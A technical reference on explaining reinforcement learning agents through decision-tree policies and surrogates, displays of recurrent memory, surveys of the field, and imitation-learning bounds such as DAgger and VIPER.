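# Explaining reinforcement learning agents with decision trees and displays of their memory

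## Policies, memory and what an explanation of them must do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that plays a game, steers a robot or controls some other process) learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. In most current work a neural network picks the action, and its thousands or millions of parameters give a reader little idea why it chose one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply these reasons. This report covers two of its approaches. One copies the agent's behaviour into a decision tree, which a person can read as a set of if-then rules. The other displays or simplifies the memory that some agents carry from step to step.

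### The decision problem

The T-maze is a very small task, but it is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A corridor leads to a junction, and a cue at the start indicates whether the agent should turn left or right there. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. The reward is +1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong turn and −0.01 for failing to advance along the corridor.

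Suppose first that the cue stays visible all the way. The maze is then a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$ (here, the cue and the agent's position), a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything an optimal choice requires. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action. It can name a single action for each state or, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, give each action a probability. One run from start to end is an episode, and the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards is its trajectory. The return is the total reward of the episode, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 +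 \dots$

The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent is two moves short of the junction, with a policy that always turns the correct way there. Moving forward brings rewards of 0, 0 and +1, the last discounted twice, so its Q-value is 0.81. Turning too early, if it leaves the agent in place, brings a reward of −0.01 and delays the later rewards by one step, so its Q-value is −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.719. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value therefore moves forward. But the value 0.81 contains no information about the junction or the cue, which will matter for explaining where an agent is heading.

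### When the agent has to remember

If the cue disappears after the first step, the agent sees the same thing at the junction whether it should go left or right. An agent without memory then gets an average reward of zero from its turn, provided both cues are equally common. This is partial observability, meaning that the current observation leaves out something the agent needs. To study it in controlled conditions, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten games in paired versions, one that shows the full state and one that hides part of it.

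The past can fill the gap. As Wang and colleagues point out, the whole trajectory so far has the Markov property even where a single observation lacks it. But the trajectory grows with every step, so a recurrent network compresses it into a vector of fixed length, the hidden state $h_t$:

$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$

At each step, the learned function $f$ combines the old hidden state with the new observation $o_t$, and the policy picks its action $a_t$ from the result. (The version in POPGym Arcade also feeds in the previous action and passes the policy a separate summary, but the idea is the same.) In the T-maze, $f$ has to store the cue in $h$ on the first step and keep it there along the corridor until the policy uses it at the junction.

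The amount of information the hidden state must hold can sometimes be calculated. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that in a T-maze with $R$ possible cues, it must hold $\log_2 R$ bits at every step of the corridor and none after the junction. Among the trained networks that met the paper's test of sufficient memory, those with a one-bit cue carried between 1.00 and 1.50 bits, and those with a two-bit cue carried 2.00. The vector that holds this information can be far larger than the information requires, and its entries aren't labelled to show which ones matter. For example, the agent shown in DRLViz, a visual display tool, has a vector of 128 numbers.

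### Decision trees as policies

A decision tree replaces the network's arithmetic with a chain of comparisons. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) writes the comparison at each internal node as $x_j > \phi$, where $x_j$ is one feature of the observation and $\phi$ is a threshold. If the comparison is true, the procedure goes to the left child, and otherwise to the right. It repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which specifies the action.

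The standard example is CartPole, in which a pole stands hinged on a cart and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. The observation is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which it turns. Every step with the pole up earns one point. The episode ends if the pole tips past 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, the limits in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, show a tree that balances the pole with four leaves, and their explanation of its paths comes to this:

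```
Is the pole turning left?
├── yes: does it lean left?
│        ├── yes: push left
│        └── no:  push right
└── no:  does it lean right?
         ├── yes: push right
         └── no:  push left
```

The tree is easy to follow, but in words its four paths all amount to "push toward the side on which the pole leans", which would take only one test. If the two lower tests split exactly at upright, the test on turning would have no effect. Any effect it has must therefore come from the exact thresholds, which a summary in words leaves out.

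Vos and Verwer trained this tree on the task itself. A directly trained tree like this one is the agent's whole policy, so its rules are the ones the agent follows. A tree surrogate instead imitates the choices of a network, the teacher, that has already learned the task. People can read the surrogate in place of the teacher, but its rules only describe the teacher and can be wrong about it.

A tree that copies another model can also perform poorly. On CartPole, where the maximum return is 500, Silva and colleagues report an average of 499.5 for their directly trained tree and 66.3 for an ordinary tree they fitted to the recorded decisions of their best model. The low score is partly due to the simple copying method. VIPER, a 2018 imitation method that collects further runs in the environment, averaged 367 in Vos and Verwer's tests, though its results varied widely between training runs.

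The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of decisions on which it picks the same action as its teacher. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, write it as

$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(x) = \pi(x)]$

where $\hat\pi$ is the tree, $\pi$ the teacher, and the sum counts agreements over $N$ states. For trees that imitate the controllers of simulated drones, they measured 97.9% on 20,000 decisions held back from the fitting. Most of the art lay in the inputs: trees that worked from the drones' raw observations reached only 78.2%, and the rest came from features that the researchers designed by hand. Nor does high fidelity make a tree readable. At a depth of 15 these trees have about 1,800 tests for each drone.

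A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which states it was measured on. Farooq and Iqbal took their states from episodes, so common situations count most. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a grid over CartPole's positions, angles and velocities, which gives states the agent may hardly ever enter the same weight as common ones.

A worse problem for behaviour over many steps is that a tree can agree with its teacher on almost every decision and still fail often. In the T-maze with a vanishing cue, suppose a perfect agent with memory moves forward nine times and then turns. A tree that sees only the current observation can copy all nine moves, but it has to guess at the junction. It agrees with its teacher on 9.5 decisions out of 10 on average, a fidelity of 95%, yet it fails half of all episodes. With a corridor of 99 moves,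 its fidelity would be 99.5% and it would still fail half of all episodes. Outcomes therefore need a separate check. Farooq and Iqbal made one and found that the safety properties they had verified on the trees held for the original networks to within 0.6 percentage points.

A teacher that samples its actions, as language-model agents commonly do, may also choose differently when given the same information again. The surrogate is then counted wrong for failing to predict a choice that was partly chance. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by rerunning the teacher on the same information and measuring how often it repeats its recorded decision. The paper then divides the surrogate's accuracy, averaged over the kinds of action, by that rate. If the surrogate's accuracy is 72% and the teacher repeats its decisions 80% of the time, the surrogate scores 0.9.

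### Three things called memory

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* that researchers use the word "memory" for quite different things and often test something other than what they claim to test. Three senses of the word matter for explanation, because each leaves a different object to inspect.

Memory, in the sense introduced above, means the hidden state of a recurrent network. This state is a row of unlabelled numbers that changes at every step and directly influences the next action.

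Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a stored list of past transitions that each record a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Training draws on these records repeatedly, but in the standard design the finished agent does not consult them when it acts. The buffer can still explain a good deal about what the agent learned. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed buffer. The agent expected to go bust more often than a well-trained agent did, so it played too cautiously and stopped drawing cards early.

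In a language-model agent, where a model trained on text chooses the actions, memory is usually text. The context is the input the model receives at the current step, such as its instructions and a log of earlier actions and results. Some agents also write notes to a file and load them later. A person can read all of this without special tools, but reading alone cannot show whether a given line affects the next action.

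Even the meaning of "long-term" depends on the agent's design. Cherepanov and colleagues call memory of an event short-term if the event lies within the span of past steps that the agent processes at once, and long-term if it lies further back. A recurrent network processes one step at a time, so remembering a cue from 50 steps back requires long-term memory. A transformer processes a whole window of past steps together, so remembering the same cue requires only short-term memory if the window covers 100 steps.

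### Four questions for an explanation

An explanation of an agent that pursues a goal over a long episode must account for more than a single choice. We use four questions to assess the methods in the rest of this reference. The set is original to this reference, though each question has a basis in the literature.

1. What will the agent do next?
2. Which past events is it using?
3. What outcome is it heading for?
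4. Does the account still hold when the situation changes?

Trees are best at predicting the next action, and fidelity measures how well a surrogate does this. The T-maze shows why the prediction may depend on the past. An explanation of an agent with memory should identify the cue and show whether the agent is acting on the right one. Shchendrigin and colleagues chain many corridors together so that each new cue cancels the one before. An agent that takes a wrong turn there may have lost the cue or may be following an old one, and the wrong turn looks the same in both cases. A tree can represent this dependence on the past only if its inputs include information about the past. Farooq and Iqbal supplied such features, including the reward over the last five steps, but their trees used history in fewer than 5% of the tests, perhaps because the current state in that task already contains most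 of the information a drone needs.

People usually want to know what outcome an agent is heading for. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that people tend to look for goals and desires in an explanation, rather than the features behind a single action. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour appeal to intent. They also give a short proof that Q-values cannot, in general, provide this kind of explanation. Suppose a start state has two actions that lead down different branches, each with a best final reward of 2 and no discounting. Both actions have a Q-value of 2, and the start state has the same value, so these numbers don't show which branch the agent expects to follow. The proof covers tasks with more than one optimal policy, so it rules out a general method based on Q-values, but they may still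 suffice in particular cases.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a way to define what an agent is "heading for" without having to look inside the agent. Under its definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, a robot surgeon operates and the patient dies. Withholding surgery would not have been as good a choice even if the patient had been guaranteed to die without it, so the robot did not intend the death. In the T-maze, standing still would serve the agent as well as moving forward if it were guaranteed to put the agent at the junction just as soon (setting aside the 0.01 penalty). The agent therefore counts as intending to reach the junction, as a means to the reward.

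Saying that an agent has a goal also predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) repeats an example from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in which Romeo climbs or knocks down a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at the wall. Recordings of runs without obstacles cannot show which of these an agent resembles, so an explanation that fits every recorded episode may fail at the first obstacle. Testing the explanation requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the agent's memory or surroundings to see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. For example, to test the claim that a T-maze agent stores the cue in its hidden state, a researcher can take the hidden state from a run with a left cue, put it into a run with a right cue halfway down the corridor, and watch which way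 the agent turns.

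## What the surveys of explainable reinforcement learning found

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning sort papers by what each method explains and how, which shows where researchers have put their effort. The survey by Saulières, from October 2026, covers more than 250 papers. Four earlier surveys covered 25, 31, 49 and 59.

### What Saulières counted

Saulières started from 12 earlier surveys, followed citations from the papers in them, and searched Google Scholar for words such as "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent". The survey included any paper that proposed or used an explanation method, regardless of its citation count. The selection stops at 2024.

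The taxonomy then classifies each method by what it explains and how. A method can explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a single action.

| Target | How the method explains it | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (176) | A policy in readable form, such as a tree or a set of rules | 88 |
| | A readable version of the decision problem (its states, transitions or rewards) | 49 |
| | A summary of the agent's behaviour | 29 |
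| | Visual analysis | 10 |
| Sequence (13) | Comparison with an alternative sequence | 6 |
| | The steps, states or actions that mattered most | 4 |
| | A readable version of the decision problem | 3 |
| Single action (90) | The features that influenced the choice | 54 |
| | The outcome to expect from it | 31 |
| | Both | 4 |

Of the 88 works with readable policies, 34 fit a surrogate to a trained network and 54 train the readable policy directly. Trees are the most common surrogate, with 17 works. Only 10 works train a tree directly, and Saulières says that four of these did not aim at interpretability. One of the four is missing from the survey's table of the ten, so six or seven did aim at it. Direct training is therefore more common overall, but researchers who wanted a readable tree have mostly fitted one to a network.

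Some of the survey's counts are slightly inconsistent. The rows for single actions add up to 89, not 90, and the surrogates it lists by name add up to 35. Some papers count under more than one target. Saulières describes about 30 of the entries as coming from work with other aims that happens to produce something readable, and counts 238 papers as squarely within the field.

None of this changes the broad picture, but the gaps in coverage matter more. The ten directly trained trees do not include Vos and Verwer's 2024 method, which produced the four-leaf CartPole tree. A search that starts from earlier surveys also tends to find more of the kinds of work those surveys covered. The 2024 cutoff excludes the drone trees and most of the memory experiments described above, which date from 2026. The counts are best read as a rough guide to what researchers studied up to 2024.

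### Other ways to divide the field

Saulières finds no agreement on how to classify these methods. According to Saulières, Puiutta and Veith (2020) borrowed two distinctions from research on classifiers, models that assign an input to a category. The first is between local explanations, which cover one choice, and global ones, which cover the whole policy. The second is between intrinsic explanations, which come from a model that people can read as it stands, and post-hoc ones, which are produced after training. Trees fit this scheme well, since a directly trained tree is global and intrinsic and a tree surrogate is global and post-hoc. An explanation of an episode fits badly because an episode is more than one choice but less than a whole policy. Neither distinction separates agents with memory from agents without it.

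In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Qing and colleagues instead divide methods by the component they explain: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. They reason that nobody can yet explain the whole process at once, so researchers explain it in parts. Memory is not one of the four, but a recurrent network's hidden state would presumably belong with the agent's model, since "state" here refers to the reinforcement learning problem, not the network's internals.

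A third approach is to sort papers by application. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, selected 62 papers and then dropped three. Video games were the most common application, followed by the guidance of drones, cars and ships. Games are convenient because they run quickly on modest hardware and their scores can serve as rewards. But a method that works in a game with fixed rules may not work as well elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about the evidence.

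Hickling and colleagues name three common types of method: trees that mimic a network, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an image that influence an action), and numerical scores for each input. Displays of memory are not among them. Their review includes only papers that explain a network that is not readable in itself, so it excludes directly trained trees.

Other surveys have narrower or more practical aims. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, concentrate on interpretability and suggest large language models as a direction for further research. Bekkemoen (2024), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, tries to match methods to the questions that users and other stakeholders ask. The position paper *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) classifies methods by six aspects of explainability and stresses the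 gap between the people who produce an explanation and those who receive it. Some surveys cover a single application. For example, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards transparent 6G AI-RAN*, survey work on agents that divide a mobile network's resources among its uses.

### Trees: one action or a whole policy?

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), whose survey has the same main title as Saulières's, chose 49 representative papers from 92 candidates and sorted them into three groups. The first, "feature importance", covers explanations of the immediate context of a single action. The second covers explanations of the learning process and the decision problem, including the experiences and rewards that shaped the agent. The third, "policy-level", covers explanations of long-term behaviour.

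Their taxonomy and Saulières's often put the same method in different places:

| Method | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, which fits a tree to a network | Feature importance | Policy: surrogate tree |
| TripleTree, a tree that also tracks value and changes of state | Feature importance | Policy: readable decision problem |
| Yau and colleagues' predictions of intended outcomes | Learning process and decision problem | Single action: expected outcome |
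| Conversion of a recurrent network into a Moore machine | Policy-level | Policy: surrogate graph |

Saulières grants that a tree explains the choice of action in a given situation, but classifies it as a policy-level explanation because its main product is a readable form of the whole policy. Both classifications are partly right, since a tree covers every state the agent could meet but gives only the next action for each. The CartPole tree, for instance, shows which way to push but not whether the pole will stay up. To find that out, a reader has to work out how the cart and pole respond to the push, apply the tree to the new state, and repeat. The tree contains no information about how the surroundings respond, so calling it a "policy-level" explanation does not mean that it explains long-term behaviour.

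Milani and colleagues also question how far to trust a surrogate, because it learns from the states its teacher visited and may do badly in new ones.

Directly trained trees avoid that problem but share another, which is that each ordinary test uses a single feature and so can only cut the space of states parallel to an axis. If the right action depends on a combination of features, such as the pole's angle plus some multiple of its turning speed, an ordinary tree needs many tests to approximate the boundary in steps. Seven of the 17 surrogate methods let a node test a weighted sum of features instead, which can draw such a boundary with one test but is harder to put into words. Four others change the inputs, for example by replacing the pixels of a game screen with the objects on it and their positions.

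### Memory has no heading of its own

Saulières's taxonomy splits the work on memory among three categories. Two of the nine surrogate-graph methods convert a recurrent network into a Moore machine, a finite-state machine that attaches one action to each state. Two of the five visual toolkits, DRLViz and DynamicsExplorer, concern agents with recurrent memory. One of the directly readable policies is a state machine whose modes act as the agent's memory. That makes five works, or six counting a method that infers an agent's changing beliefs from records of its behaviour.

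The word "memory" in a title can also refer to something other than an agent's hidden state. A 2019 method called "memory-based explainable reinforcement learning" records transitions during training and uses them to estimate the probability that an action will lead to the goal. These estimates can help explain a choice, but the record is closer to a replay buffer than to a hidden state.

Milani and colleagues come closest to a separate category, with a policy-level heading called "Convert RNN" (a recurrent neural network). It contains the two methods that extract Moore machines and a third paper, DeepSynth. Saulières places DeepSynth among the directly readable policies because it builds a state machine from sequences of objects that the agent sees and uses that machine to guide training. The "Convert RNN" heading leaves out visual displays such as DRLViz, so neither taxonomy brings together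 the two main ways to explain a recurrent agent's memory, displaying it and simplifying it.

One likely reason for the small numbers is the choice of test problems. In CartPole, for example, the agent observes the speeds directly and can balance the pole without remembering anything. Researchers who work on such problems have no agent memory to explain.

### Long-term behaviour

Saulières found only 13 works that explain a sequence of steps, fewer than for any other target of explanation. Saulières suggests this is because the field took its methods from work on classifiers, which usually explains either one decision or the whole model. Milani and colleagues also call long-term behaviour important but less studied, and they place nine of the 49 papers they reviewed in that category.

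Still, the figure of 13 understates the work on where an agent is heading, because much of it is filed under other targets. Some is among the policy summaries. One of these methods, HIGHLIGHTS, picks out short sequences around important states, and measures the importance of a state by

$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$

If the best action in a state has a Q-value of 0.9 and the worst has 0.1, the state's importance is 0.8. If every action has a Q-value of 0.9, the state's importance is zero, however good it is. HIGHLIGHTS uses Q-values to choose which moments to show, and the viewer has to infer the goal from the clips. Another method summarises a policy as a partially ordered list of landmarks, which are intermediate points the agent tries to reach.

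More of this work explains single actions. Of the 31 works on expected outcomes, 16 describe a future state, 10 describe a future reward, and five, including Yau and colleagues' method, describe a whole sequence. Not all of these explanations describe what the agent itself expects. Yau and colleagues train a map of the states that the agent expects to reach, while Saulières's earlier method uses the environment's transition and reward functions to work out the best, worst and most probable scenarios. Saulières's method can predict what will happen after an action, but the agent may have learned to expect something else.

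Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that the division into separate fields is part of the problem. They want researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics to treat the explanation of sequential decisions as one subject, so that the fields can share ideas. Saulières also recommends the literature on planning, where researchers already study questions such as why a plan contains one action and not another. These ideas may not transfer easily, though, because an explanation of a planner can refer to its stated goal and explicit plan, and a trained network usually provides neither.

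### What the field still needs

Saulières lists four needs: comparisons between methods, better metrics, user studies, and interfaces that make the methods usable. The survey reports that, of the 238 papers squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method and 55 include a user study. The matching figures may be a coincidence or a mistake, but if both are right, about 77% of the papers lack a comparison and the same share lack a user study.

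Earlier surveys had similar complaints. According to Hickling and colleagues, Wells and Bednarz (2021) reviewed 25 papers and found little testing and many demonstrations that used very simple models or would not scale. Wells and Bednarz also thought the explanations often gave people too much information. Vouros (2022) reviewed 31 studies and found it hard to say what makes an explanation good, because nobody had studied that question for AI. Vouros also called for a shared toolbox of methods.

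Saulières wants a common way to compare all methods and more varied metrics for each type. One existing proposal, from 2020s research on explainable AI in general, has four metrics: the loss of performance when a readable model replaces the opaque one, the simplicity of the readable model, the number of elements in the explanation, and its stability. These would be of limited help in judging explanations of memory, because a tree surrogate could do well on all four and still fail to identify the past event the agent relies on.

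Saulières argues that every method should be tested with at least a user study, because explanations are meant for people. But a user study alone cannot establish that an explanation is true. Milani and colleagues warn that a plausible but invalid explanation of an agent's reasons can increase people's trust in it without good grounds. To detect an invalid explanation, researchers have to check it against the agent.

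Saliency maps are popular but still need such a check. Saulières counted 32 works on them, compared with 27 on trees of both kinds. Yet Milani and colleagues, citing a 2020 study by Atrey, Clary and Jensen, report that saliency is seen as insufficient to explain these agents because the conclusions people draw from it are highly subjective. Atrey and colleagues developed a way to test such conclusions by changing the image and checking whether the agent responds as the map would suggest.

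## Proofs about copying a policy into a tree

Milani and colleagues point out that a tree surrogate may do badly in states its teacher never reached. The tree's own choices can lead it into such states if someone runs it in the teacher's place or uses it to predict a whole episode. Researchers in imitation learning, which studies how to copy a policy from examples of its behaviour, have proved how much difference this can make. Most of their results apply to any kind of copy, including trees.

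### Why errors compound

The simplest way to copy a policy is behaviour cloning, which involves running the teacher, logging each state with the action the teacher chose, and fitting a model to predict the action from the state. The fitting treats the logged examples as unrelated. Behaviour cloning produced the CartPole tree that averaged 66.3 in Silva and colleagues' tests.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from small errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the copy's rate of disagreement with the teacher in the states that the teacher visits, so that its fidelity there is $1-\varepsilon$. Then

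$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$

where $\hat\pi$ is the copy and $\pi^*$ the teacher. The reasoning is short. Until its first mistake, the copy is in the same states as the teacher would be. The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake the copy may be somewhere the log never covered, and nothing limits how badly it does there, so the mistake can cost up to $T$. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

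With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound allows an extra cost of 100. But 100 is also the highest cost possible in 100 steps, so the bound is vacuous: it would hold for a copy that failed at every step. To guarantee an extra cost of no more than 1, the copy would need a fidelity of 99.99%. If the errors are independent, the chance of an episode without any disagreement is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. (Errors that cluster in a few episodes would leave more of the others clean, and some disagreements do no harm because either action would have worked.)

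The worst case can happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The model errs 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item. When it predicts from its own previous output instead, the quoted formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items, compared with one if the errors were independent. The formula fits a sequence in which one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

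Ross and colleagues also saw the problem in two video games, with simple linear controllers as the copies. In a kart race, a controller trained on a human driver's laps kept falling off the track. More laps didn't help, because they were all similar and contained few examples of how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against one, because the log had no examples of how to get free.

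### DAgger: labels for the copy's own states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. Run the teacher, log its decisions and fit a first copy to them.
2. Run the copy, and record which action the teacher would have taken in each state the copy reaches.
3. Add these labelled states to the data and fit a new copy to everything collected so far.
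4. Repeat, and keep the copy that does best on validation.

In step 2 the copy stays in control and the teacher only supplies labels. Labeling can be a lot of work for a person, but a trained network can label as many states as needed. DAgger therefore suits tree surrogates well, as long as the researchers can run the environment.

The bound for DAgger is

$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$

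Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy of the permitted kind (such as a tree of a given depth) on the states from all $N$ rounds. The last term does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action adds one unit of cost and the teacher can then recover, $u$ is 1, and an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps adds a cost of about 1 instead of 100.

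The bound is linear in $T$ only if $u$ stays small. In CartPole, a wrong push when the pole is about to tip can lose every remaining point. In that case $u$ is close to $T$, and $uT\varepsilon$ is back to about 100. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call this property of a task its "recoverability" in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

DAgger worked well in the experiments. Its kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, and its Mario covered about 3,000 units of a course roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses the same contrast between quadratic and linear growth to argue about how language-model agents should learn from a teacher.

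The proof requires a learning method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this from a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, but the loss for fitting a tree isn't convex. How low $\varepsilon_N$ can be also depends on which trees are permitted. If every tree of the chosen depth matches the teacher poorly, the bound is correct but guarantees very little.

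### Whether a tree can match the teacher at all

More recent theory gives better guarantees for behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues agree that the quadratic bound is tight for the usual analysis, even in problems with three states. But they prove a better bound using the logarithmic loss, which penalises the copy more when it gave the teacher's action a lower probability. If the teacher always picks the same action in a given state, and one set of parameters serves every step, the copy's shortfall in reward relative to the teacher grows at most linearly with the episode's length. If the total reward also has a fixed cap, the shortfall doesn't grow with length at all. Their tests on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider agreed with this.

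The main results assume that the copy can represent the teacher's policy exactly. A large network copying another network may come close to meeting this assumption, but a small tree usually won't, because its boundaries are a few straight cuts and the teacher's can have any shape.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) shows that an algorithm can efficiently recover a small tree from a network that computes the same function, if each partial path through the tree (such as "the pole leans left and is turning left") equals a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. This holds at least for yes-or-no inputs that are all equally likely. For other distributions of inputs, the running time can double with each extra level of depth. In the paper's experiments, the method extracted trees from networks that had themselves learned their functions from trees. Boix-Adserà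 also acknowledges that networks learn functions that no small tree can represent.

If no available copy can match the teacher exactly, errors can compound again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares how far the trajectories of a fitted copy and of the best available copy differ from the teacher's. It proves that for any method that adds up errors step by step, including methods like DAgger that collect labels interactively, the fitted copy can be worse by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Other methods avoid this growth in principle, but the known ones take too much computation to be practical. One of the paper's examples of a teacher that can't be matched is a policy that depends on the full history, when the copy can use only the current state.

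Some work instead tries to guarantee fidelity itself. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) notes that practical methods for extracting trees from networks lack such guarantees, and uses the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning to supply one. As a simple illustration, if a finished tree agrees with its teacher on all of 299 fresh, independently drawn states, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of disagreement is below 1%, but only for states from the same source as the sample. If the sample came from the teacher's episodes, a 1% error rate is too high for Ross and Bagnell's bound to give any information about an episode of 100 steps.

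### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to trees and called the result VIPER. They had found that DAgger grew much larger trees than necessary. Part of the reason is that it treats all disagreements alike, though some cost almost nothing and others lose the game. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning often has Q-values that tell these apart, so VIPER gives each state the weight

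$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$

where $V(s)$ is the return the teacher expects from state $s$. The weight is the amount that the worst possible action would lose. For a teacher that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, it equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose its clips.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the current policy for $M$ episodes. In the first round this is the teacher, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
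2. Label each visited state with the teacher's action and add it to the data.
3. Draw a training set from the data, with each state's chance of selection proportional to $w(s)$.
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one split at a time.
5. After $N$ rounds, keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

In the T-maze, the weighting strongly favors the junction. Without discounting, an early turn in the corridor loses 0.01 and a wrong turn at the junction loses 2 (the difference between +1 and −1), so the junction gets 200 times the weight of a corridor state. If the agent makes 19 forward moves and one turn, the junction accounts for 5% of the logged decisions but about 91% of the training set after step 3.

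Bastani and colleagues also use an artificial problem to show why fidelity, or plain agreement with the teacher, can mislead. A row of states has a large reward $T$ off to the side near its left end and a slightly smaller reward, $T - \alpha$, at its right end. The teacher walks left and then steps down to collect the large reward. One copy always goes left. It agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the step down, so it walks past the reward and earns nothing. Another copy always goes right. It disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but earns only $\alpha$ less. The first copy has higher fidelity, even though the second does better on a loss based on Q-values.

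The guarantee takes this loss into account:

$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$

The formula no longer contains the factor $u$, but $\varepsilon_N$ now includes a similar quantity, because each error counts in proportion to its state's weight. The bound is still better than DAgger's when the copy is accurate in the states where mistakes do the most harm, since it no longer counts harmless disagreements as if they were the worst mistakes.

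However, Bastani and colleagues proved this for Q-DAgger, a general version of the method that uses a convex loss, and not for VIPER itself. No known procedure for fitting trees meets the proof's requirements, and they call their use of CART a heuristic. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with $T^2$, which is a million for an episode of 1,000 steps, whereas their run on Pong used 80. Evidence that VIPER works therefore has to come from tests.

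### Tree sizes and scores

On Atari Pong, the teacher was a deep Q-network that played from the screen's pixels. The tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead. Both averaged a perfect 21 points over 50 games. The smallest trees that reached a given score were:

| Score in Atari Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
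| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

Gaining the last point, from 20 to 21, takes a tree with six times as many nodes, which suggests that much of the larger tree deals with rare situations.

For CartPole, Bastani and colleagues used a version in which the cart should also move to the right, with a maximum score of 200. A tree with three nodes, one test and two actions, reached that maximum. The tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that needs continuous forces instead of a choice between a few actions, was harder to read because it had 9,757 nodes. It earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. That score is rather encouraging, because continuous control is in theory the hardest case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors in this setting can grow exponentially, whatever learning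 procedure is used on the recorded data.

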